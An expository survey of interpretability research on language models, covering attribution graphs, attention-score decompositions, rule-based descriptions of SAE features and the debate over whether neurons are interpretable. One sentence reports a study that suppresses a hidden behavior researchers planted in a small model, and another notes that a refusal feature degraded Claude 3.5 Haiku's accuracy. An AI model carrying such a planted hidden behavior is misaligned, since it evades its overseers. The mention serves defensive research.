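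The graph also shows only active features, but a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To see this, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

Each graph describes one prompt, and the model may use different features for what looks like the same job on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The weights between features are fixed across prompts, but they aren't enough by themselves to find rules that hold across prompts, because many large weights connect features that are never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights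 as connections that arise because so many features share one residual stream, and that are irrelevant or even harmful to what the model does. A list of a feature's strongest connections can therefore suggest a role that the feature never plays.

The graph's most serious gap is that it doesn't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph explains this with an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. That's true but unhelpful, since we want to know why the model attended to "Sally" and not to some other word. The graph can't show this because it treats attention as fixed. Work on two-layer models had already explained such cases with induction heads, so the newer method was a step back in this respect. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the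 answer "B" to the letter B in the question, without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

### Explaining where the model looks

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this. A head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, one can multiply out the product:

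$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Position $q$ attends to position $k$. The numbers $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, and the vectors $v$ are their directions. This is Elhage and colleagues' table of attention scores with features in place of tokens. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, but sorting the pairs by size puts the important ones first.

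Tracing features also requires knowing which attention heads carried each edge. Between distant layers, there are too many possible routes through heads to check, so Kamath and colleagues put an SAE at every layer and let each edge cross only one layer. They used SAEs instead of transcoders because the transcoder-like alternatives produced larger errors. As a result, links through MLP layers depend on the prompt, a problem that transcoders had solved.

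In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already copied onto the first "Sally" the fact that the previous word was "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues stopped the heads from matching on the "name of aunt or uncle" features, the model no longer repeated "Sally" and instead suggested common names for aunts. For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes hid most of the computation that produced this feature.

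The attention scores sometimes contradicted the obvious guess about how the model answered a question. When it was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated color was right and others if it was wrong, so the model didn't seem to be recalling the banana's color and comparing it with the one in the question.

These are single prompts, but a later study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) measured an effect on a whole dataset. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question began with a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. A refusal feature interacted with harm-related features to push attention away from the right answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%.

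However, explaining the scores doesn't fully explain the attention. A head may attend to one word mainly because the others had low scores, and researchers still have to search for such cases by hand. A head can also do several jobs, and Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) warn in *HeadVis* that what a head does on a narrow task rarely matches what it does on text in general.

Another option is to train dictionaries specifically for attention. *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* notes that differences among very low scores have no effect, since those positions get almost no attention anyway, so a dictionary that tries to reproduce them wastes capacity. Its method learns to reproduce the attention pattern instead. In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, extended this approach to all of GPT-2. One transcoder produces sparse features for the position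 that looks and another for the positions it can look at, with roughly 10 to 20 active features per token in each. For head $h$, their reconstructions give the score

$$\hat{S}_{h,t,s} = \frac{\hat{q}_{t,h} \cdot \hat{k}_{s,h}}{8}$$

where $\hat{q}_{t,h}$ comes from the current token $t$ and $\hat{k}_{s,h}$ from the earlier token $s$. Two more kinds of transcoder replace the information that heads move and the MLP layers. In principle, one can then trace a behavior through features alone, including the choice of where to look. Errors from every replaced part could still add up, which is why Kamath and colleagues had avoided replacing attention.

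The research group OpenMOSS has built something similar for the larger Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now generate its graphs. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead changes the model through further training. Models of up to 7 billion parameters kept their performance while using less than 0.5% of their attention connections. That leaves far less to explain, but the explanation applies to the retrained model.

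### How far can the graphs be trusted?

Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for using the graph to choose experiments. When they changed features in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over later layers, and larger dictionaries didn't help, so a long chain of edges deserves less confidence than a short one.

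*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) identifies a reason why predictions fail in graphs built from top-k SAEs. Suppose three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, and $k$ is 2, so only the first two are active. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature takes its place. The second feature's activation drops from 3.0 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph holds the set of active features fixed, so it predicts only that the second activation falls to 2.8.

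Li tested this on pairs of SAEs in neighboring layers of two small Pythia models. Removing a single feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then picks the top $k$ again. On the main pair of SAEs, the margin graph cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

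The margin graph gave worse predictions of the model's output than the standard graph, even though it predicted the features better. On subject-verb agreement, the average error was 0.285 with the margin graph, 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.237 when predicting no change. The example above shows how this can happen. The scores barely changed, so the model's activations probably barely changed either, but the SAE's reconstruction of them changed a lot. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels most of that jump, but Li's test left out the change in error.

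So features that switch on or off after an intervention may reflect the dictionary's cutoff more than the model. On a pair of SAEs without a top-k rule, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Li didn't test cross-layer transcoders, whose features also jump at a threshold.

Researchers can also check the method on a mechanism they already understand. When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it favors later years. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this preference to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model and built a graph for this prompt.

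The most influential features seemed to fit the task. One responded to later dates in lists of dates, even in Roman numerals, and another to large prices and percentages. But when Goodfire varied the war's starting year, the date feature promoted years above 12 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support "62" even after "1790". Another feature worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. The neurons in the earlier study had tracked the starting year much more clearly.

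I would be wrong to call this a failed replication, since the graph did find features that matter for the task.

But someone who saw only the graph and the example texts would probably have labelled the first feature "greater than", when its effect is closer to "greater than 12". A graph for a single prompt can't distinguish the two, because 1711 is the only starting year in it. Goodfire suggests that a feature's effect in isolation may differ from its role among the other features. The choice of nodes also matters, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its graphs from neurons instead of features.

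Tracing a feature back to the input also leaves out what the feature affects later in the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the color of grass. Both responded to text about green and directly promoted green-related words, but only one changed the answer when the researchers suppressed it. The other fed into features for hexadecimal color codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue.

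To find such connections, the researchers weight each fixed link by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from feature $i$ to the later feature $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their strengths, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large amount of text. This formula filters out much of the interference, since even a large weight becomes zero if the two features never occur together.

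They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 from the example texts alone. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes gave 0.446, adding its downstream connections instead gave 0.381, and using everything gave 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and even 0.355 is far from reliable. But most feature labels are based on example texts, and the score from those alone was close to guessing.

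## Can internal features be rewritten as rules about the input?

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and its nodes usually have labels that someone wrote after reading example texts. Another way to connect the two strategies is to keep a decomposition's features but replace each label with an explicit condition on the input, such as "an earlier *If* and a current *then*". The condition should hold on every prompt, and it is easier to disprove than a label like "conditional sentences" because it predicts exactly which inputs will activate the feature.

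### Logical formulas for neurons

Researchers tried this on single neurons before sparse autoencoders became common. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used photographs in which people had marked what each pixel shows, such as water, a headboard or the color pink. For each neuron in an image classifier, they looked for the logical formula over these concepts that best matched the places where the neuron was active. They measured the match by intersection over union:

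$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%, and $L$ is the set of pixels that fit the formula. The score is 1 when the two sets are identical.

For one neuron, "water" scores 0.14 and "river" scores 0.08. "Water or river" scores 0.15, and "(water or river) and not blue" scores 0.16. With 1,105 concepts there are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. It scores every concept by itself and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best again, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

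Beam search can miss a good formula whose first pieces score poorly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that always finds the best formula of a given form and length. Where concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the explanations from beam search were not the best available.

Even the best formula may not fit well. Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised Mu and Andreas's average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a poor match. Formulas are also limited to the concepts in the dataset. One neuron that detects vertical rails got the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape" because the dataset had no concept for rails.

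Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The concepts in its formulas could mostly be read directly from the input, such as whether a word occurs in the first sentence. One neuron's formula included the condition that "man" is in the first sentence but not in the second, and the neuron pushed the model toward answering "contradiction". This is a poor way to detect contradictions, and Mu and Andreas could change the model's answers by inserting words chosen from such formulas.

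*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to SAE features, replacing prose labels with patterns in a small formal language. A pattern can require an exact string, a word in any of its forms, a category such as colors, or a context such as politics. For example, one feature's pattern is a time followed by the string "p.m.". A user-study participant who saw this feature's prose label took it to mean any time in the evening.

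The patterns were about as accurate as prose labels and more reproducible. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different samples of its examples, it wrote an identical pattern 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two kinds of prose label. Features in later layers needed longer patterns with more categories. But a category doesn't specify exactly which inputs it covers, so it has some of the vagueness of a prose label. One feature had the pattern "musician" but responded to famous names like Taylor Swift, so a reader would wrongly expect it to respond to "guitarist".

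### Deriving rules from attention weights

All these methods fit a description to examples. Friedman and colleagues instead derive the condition from the weights of an attention head. They start with two dictionaries, one for the residual stream that the head reads and one for the head's output, and try to express each output feature in terms of input features.

The two scores from the "If … then" example do most of the work. For an output feature with encoder direction $u$ and input features with directions $d_k$ and $d_q$, they are

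$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

The matrices $W_V$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the head. The value score measures how much attending to feature $k$ would raise the output feature, and the attention score measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current token directs attention to $k$.

Write $f_k(x_i)$ for the strength of feature $k$ at position $i$, and $a_{t,i}$ for the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $i$. Before its threshold, the output feature then has the value

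$$\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\,\text{value}(k), \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\,\text{attn}(q,k)\Big)$$

ignoring the SAE's reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues expand attention in much the same way to explain a single prompt. The value and attention scores themselves depend only on weights, so one can use them to write rules for all prompts.

A skip-gram rule needs both scores to be high. In the first layer, such a rule is about words. One way to rank the candidates is to multiply the two scores. "If … then" ranks highest at 0.0183 (0.139 × 0.132), followed by "If … Then" at 0.0124, "If … you" at 0.0122 and "Both … én" at 0.0082.

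The gap between "then" and "you" is modest, yet the first pair explains most of what the feature does in real text. As with the links between transcoder features, a pair that never occurs can have a high score. The list's next entries after "Both … én" pair "Both" with what appear to be features for positions 69 and 81, but the passages in the experiments were only 64 tokens long.

Friedman and colleagues therefore also tried a ranking that uses a little data. It measures, on a small set of passages, how much the output feature would change if a pair's attention score changed slightly. An input dictionary with 24,576 features has about 600 million pairs, too many to check with either ranking. They instead take the 100 features with the highest value scores, find the 100 best attention partners for each, and rank those 10,000 pairs.

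### Absence and counting

Because tokens compete for a head's attention, a word can switch a feature off without acting on it directly. Another first-layer feature activates on "com" when "://" came earlier, so it seems to detect the ends of web addresses. But it doesn't activate in an address that contains "twitter", which takes attention away from "://" and adds almost nothing to the feature itself. The attention score of "com" is 0.097 with "twitter" and 0.079 with "://", while the value scores of "twitter" and "://" are −0.007 and 0.119.

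Suppose each of these input features has a strength of 5 and the head can attend only to these two earlier tokens. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://", and the output feature gets 5 × 0.119, or about 0.60. With "twitter" present, the two exponents are 25 × 0.079 and 25 × 0.097, so "://" keeps only 39% of the attention. The output feature drops to

$$0.39 \times 5 \times 0.119 + 0.61 \times 5 \times (-0.007) \approx 0.21$$

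which may be below its threshold. Almost all of the drop comes from the lost attention, and the negative value score accounts for only 0.02 of it.

Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. It is very hard to discover from the feature's strongest examples, because they don't contain the distracting word. The exception resembles absorption, where an "Asia" feature doesn't activate on India. But absorption comes from how the dictionary divides up concepts, whereas this exception comes from competition for attention within the model.

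To estimate how common absence rules are, Friedman and colleagues took the best pair for each output feature and looked for a distractor, a third feature that attracts more attention and has a negative value score. The paper's abstract reports that they found one for over a quarter of first-layer features, while its introduction reports over a third of skip-gram features. The share grows in later layers. The "twitter" arithmetic suggests that these shares are too low, because a distractor with a small positive value score would suppress the feature almost as well.

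They also tested the effect directly in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the front of texts that matched a skip-gram rule. On average, the feature's activation fell further with each copy. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that match a rule also contain its distractor.

A head can implement a counting rule if it attends to a fixed token, such as the one that marks the start of the text, as well as to the word being counted. Without the fixed token, extra copies of the word normally wouldn't change the head's output, because the head computes a weighted average. If the fixed token and each copy of "games" attract equal attention, the copies together get 1/2 of the attention when there is one copy, 2/3 when there are two and 3/4 when there are three. A feature with a threshold of 0.7 would then activate only when there are at least three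 copies. GPT-2's first layer has a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, though Friedman and colleagues found only a few such cases.

### How well do the rules fit GPT-2?

For the main test, Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 entries on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the text prefixes that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random prefixes on which it was inactive (100 of each according to the paper's main text, 150 according to its appendix). They used some of these prefixes to choose rules and others to test them.

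The test covered only skip-gram rules. A list of rules predicts that the feature is active if any rule matches. A rule matches if feature $q$ is active at the current position, feature $k$ is active at that position or an earlier one, and both scores are positive. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's active prefixes that match a rule. Using data to choose the rules gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision.

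Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. The rules fit features in later layers less well, possibly because the input dictionary is flawed or because those features depend on more than two positions.

Even a hundred rules for one feature can be easy to read if they don't interact. For a first-layer feature about cars, the list pairs earlier words such as "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with current words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". A reader would probably shorten this list back to a label, "cars", but could still check the label against the list.

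The test is also fairly lenient. A random inactive prefix rarely resembles an active one, so a rule that is much too broad can still score well. For "If … then", a hard case would be a passage that contains both words but has another "then" or a long gap between them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of examples favors recall over precision. They also test only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. And they count precision as perfect when a list of rules never predicts activity, which inflates the scores of short lists.

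### What the rules leave out

The largest omission is the MLP layers. In a model with only attention layers, one could replace each feature in a rule with that feature's own rules until only tokens remained, although the list would grow quickly. GPT-2 also has MLP layers between its attention layers. Friedman and colleagues can get an approximate description by ignoring them, but they call it incomplete. Without this approximation, a rule for a later layer has the form "feature 1,200 earlier and feature 7 now", and someone still has to label those two features from examples.

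The output feature has no formal description either. The rule for "If … then" describes when the feature activates, but not how the model then uses it.

Each rule also uses only one feature at each of two positions. Attention depends on a sum over all pairs of features, so a mismatch between the positions of "If" and "then" could outweigh a good match between the words themselves if they are far apart. The method also assumes that the feature that attracts attention is the one that carries the information. This assumption would fail for a feature that activates when the previous word is an adjective, because the head would find the previous word by its position and then read its word class.

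Some newer work focuses on these attention terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable subspaces in the attention heads of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and can recover how many dimensions a feature takes up there. If a match between two tokens depends on several dimensions at once, a long list of pairs may be an awkward way to write one simple rule. *Feature-Resolved Attention* (Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues, 2026) splits attention into contributions from features and uses these to suppress a hidden behavior that researchers had planted in a small model.

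For MLP layers, researchers had earlier tried a linear approximation. Given an output feature with direction $u$, they run the model on one input $x_0$ that activates it and compute the gradient

$$v = \nabla_x \big(u \cdot \text{MLP}(x)\big)\Big|_{x = x_0}$$

The vector $v$ is a direction in the MLP's input that should have roughly the same effect as $u$ in its output. Multiplying $v$ by the token embeddings gives a score for each token.

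In case studies from early 2024, researchers rewrote five features from one- and two-layer models as rules about the input. One feature's top examples suggested that it activated only on an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark. But the calculation also gave a high score to a Hindi letter, and when the researchers put that letter into a prompt, the feature did activate, though less strongly.

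The approximation was good near inputs that strongly activate a feature and poor elsewhere. This seriously limits its use for writing rules, because a rule must also correctly predict when the feature is inactive. The approximation sometimes failed even on active inputs. For example, attention hardly mattered in the approximation of a feature that responds to the end of words like "doesn't", but replacing the attention output changed the feature's activation considerably. In the two-layer model, one second-layer feature had unusually large links to 512 first-layer features, far too many for a readable rule. Transcoders avoid the gradient, and Friedman and colleagues suggest trying them as the input features for attention rules.

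### Reading both ends of a feature from the weights

A rule about the input covers only what activates a feature. Liu and Deng point out that an SAE feature has two directions, and that most work looks at only one of them. For feature $i$, the encoder direction $w_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$ each give a list of token scores:

$$\text{input}_i = W_E\, w_i, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_U\, \text{norm}(d_i)$$

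Here $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final normalization. Computing the two lists requires no text. The first shows which tokens would directly activate the feature, as in the Polish-surname example, and the second shows which next tokens the feature would directly promote.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualified, judged by the output list. That share depends heavily on the thresholds they chose. For the 9B model, it fell from 50% to 10% as they made the thresholds stricter. The pattern across layers changed much less.

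In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any early features had a coherent output list, but over half of those in the last layer did. Coherent input lists were common in the first layers but had almost disappeared a third of the way through the network. So for most of Llama's depth, one can't read a feature's condition by comparing the feature directly with the token embeddings. There may still be a rule in terms of tokens, but it would have to include what the layers between the embeddings and the feature do.

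In the two Gemma models, both lists were clearest in the early and late layers. This pattern is harder to interpret because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next one, and its encoder and decoder directions are often similar. A late feature's "input" tokens may therefore be the tokens it promotes.

Liu and Deng checked the output lists by ablation. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparison feature that was active at the same place and had a decoder direction of similar length changed that score by only about 0.02 to 0.13. This is good evidence for the output side, but it can't confirm the input side because removing a feature doesn't test what activated it.

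Other features mainly affect where the next layer attends. Liu and Deng identified these features by multiplying decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices. In the typical pair, removing a feature that strongly directs attention changed the head's attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. A list of a feature's input or output tokens could miss this role completely.

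### Different meanings at input and output

A single label for a feature would be enough if what activates it usually matched what it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two match using DAFI, an AI agent that describes what activates an SAE feature and what it promotes separately, and revises both descriptions as it gathers evidence.

To test an input description, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that shouldn't. The description passes if at least 80% of the prompts in each group behave as expected. To test an output description, the agent amplifies the feature and records which next tokens become more likely. The description passes if the tokens it includes account for at least half of the total increase, after a penalty for tokens it wrongly includes.

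The agent can find evidence without a collection of texts by putting every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The …" and recording the feature's response. On 100 features, descriptions that started from these inputs had a final average input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those that started from ordinary examples. A single template would miss a condition like "If … then", but the agent can change the words around the token.

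Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, 215 had passing descriptions of both what they respond to and what they promote. For 70.7% of these, the two descriptions had different meanings. Most of the differing pairs were related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations, such as "Malibu" and "Puglia", and another responds to currencies and promotes the names of countries. For 7% of the 215 features, the two descriptions had no established connection. One such feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

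The difference between the ends is unsurprising, since a language model has to predict the next word, which is usually not the one it just read. The exact percentage depends on how different the ends must be to count as two meanings. A feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "enacted" and "statutes" counts as having two meanings, while one that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as having one. I don't see much difference between those cases. A language model helped sort the pairs and the researchers reviewed them, so a stricter or looser reader might get quite a different percentage, although only a very loose one would give "currency" and "Mexican" the same label.

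The result limits what a rule about the input can explain. An exact rule for the tourism feature would predict when it activates, but nobody could infer from the rule that amplifying the feature promotes "Malibu". Liu and Deng's token test would probably miss the connection too, because destination names aren't spelled alike. A link in an attribution graph connects one feature's output to the next feature's input. If both features are labeled only by what activates them, the link can look like a mistake even when it is correct.

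Detecting a topic requires the input description, while steering the model requires the output description. Knowing both seems to help even with steering. Liu and colleagues had a language model use DAFI's descriptions and scores to choose among features for 500 concepts. Averaged over the number of features kept, the steering score was 23% higher than with no selection and 31% higher than with an existing filter that uses only outputs.

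## Can neurons and weights serve as parts for both approaches?

Almost every rule in the last section described a feature from a learned dictionary, so a mistake in the dictionary would carry over into the rule. Researchers can avoid this by using the network's own neurons and weights, which exist before anyone trains a second model. A neuron's weights also determine exactly what it reads and what it adds. If neurons were also easy to understand, people working down from the activations and people working up from the inputs could use the same parts. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the usual objection, that most neurons are polysemantic, was largely a mistake.

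### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers used to attribute this to superposition, which occurs when a network has more features to represent than neurons. Nick Cammarata, who led the work on curve detectors in the same network, helped establish that explanation but now rejects it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

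One could test whether the neuron responds to V shapes in general by drawing some that belong to neither cats nor cars, much as Cammarata did with artificial curves. If the neuron responded to them, a rule about lines and angles could replace the label "cats and cars". If it didn't, the V shape would just be a similarity between cats and cars that somebody noticed afterwards.

Cammarata also takes back another example. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature whose signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does so, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

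The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are better evidence. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Models across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had less specific neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several. If a shortage of neurons made networks represent unrelated things with the same neuron, the smallest models should have been the hardest to interpret.

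Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns new features during training that build on the ones it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only examples of what activates the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

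This explains why the neuron responds to both, but a bottom-up description would still have to list the letters and the phrase separately. People can also think of a link between almost any two things, so the explanation is more convincing when someone has watched the neuron develop than when they work out the connection later.

### One main job

In many current language models, a neuron computes

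$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

and adds $a\,d$ to the residual stream. Here $x$ is the MLP layer's input at one position, and $g$, $u$ and $d$ are the neuron's own weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is nearly closed when $g \cdot x$ is well below zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, which means that the same neuron can add $d$ in one context and subtract it in another. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and describes each one separately.

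Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies found neurons far less interpretable. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

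The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict reader could count those as extra jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp criticism. The news report, which relies on MIT Technology Review, describes two of the objections. Christopher Potts, of Stanford University, thought the essay offered little more than a hunch and didn't make the hard problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

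Hilton's figure seems to be shorthand for "almost nothing" rather than a measurement. It doesn't conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could correctly label the two neurons of network A "how many are on" and "both are on" without knowing that the output subtracts twice the second from the first. In a large model, such combinations can involve thousands of neurons.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

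Potts's first objection was fairer in October than it is now. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, reported measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One shared expert is always on.

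Tigges and colleagues first tested whether the model needs all its active neurons. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations in every layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

That may be a larger drop in performance than it sounds. In the earlier comparison, an SAE at one place in Gemma-2-9B raised the loss by 2.8%, which erased more than a third of its lead over the 2B model. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Tigges and colleagues changed every layer at once and used different models and texts.

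The test also left the shared expert unchanged. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

inneratom-ai then ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The allowed rise in loss was always 2.9%, and the question was how many neurons a model had to keep on each token to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary dense models, where every token uses the whole MLP layer, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them.

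| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons matters more than the share for anyone who wants to read the computation, because nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token. However, this is the number needed to preserve nearly all of the model's predictive ability. Explaining one particular output may take far fewer, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. Ranking neurons by activation is also crude, because a strong activation may have little effect on the output, so a better ranking might need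 fewer neurons.

The router may account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. It isn't clear that this applies to the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

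### Do the descriptions predict anything?

Having few active neurons would be little help if a neuron's strong activations each meant something different. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation in each context and which later ones it affected, then clustered the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

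AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. In the first test, a language model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is as easy as the one in Friedman and colleagues' tests of skip-gram rules, so a description that was much too broad could still score well.

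The second test is harder because the description must predict how strongly the neuron activates, not just whether it does. A language model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values in the network with these estimates. Ablating a neuron damages the network's predictions, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if ablation did 10 units of damage and the best possible replacement could repair 8, a score of 73% would mean repairing about 5.8. The test covers only strong activations.

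In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, and some of that text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but it can't show that they identify everything.

The choice of text affects all of these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most useful when a model does something unexpected, so researchers should test them on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. An explanation should also predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does. This standard seems sensible, and high scores against random text don't meet it.

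### What neurons add to the stream

A neuron that responds to several things may still have only one effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the apostle, although it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron if one considers only what activates it. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

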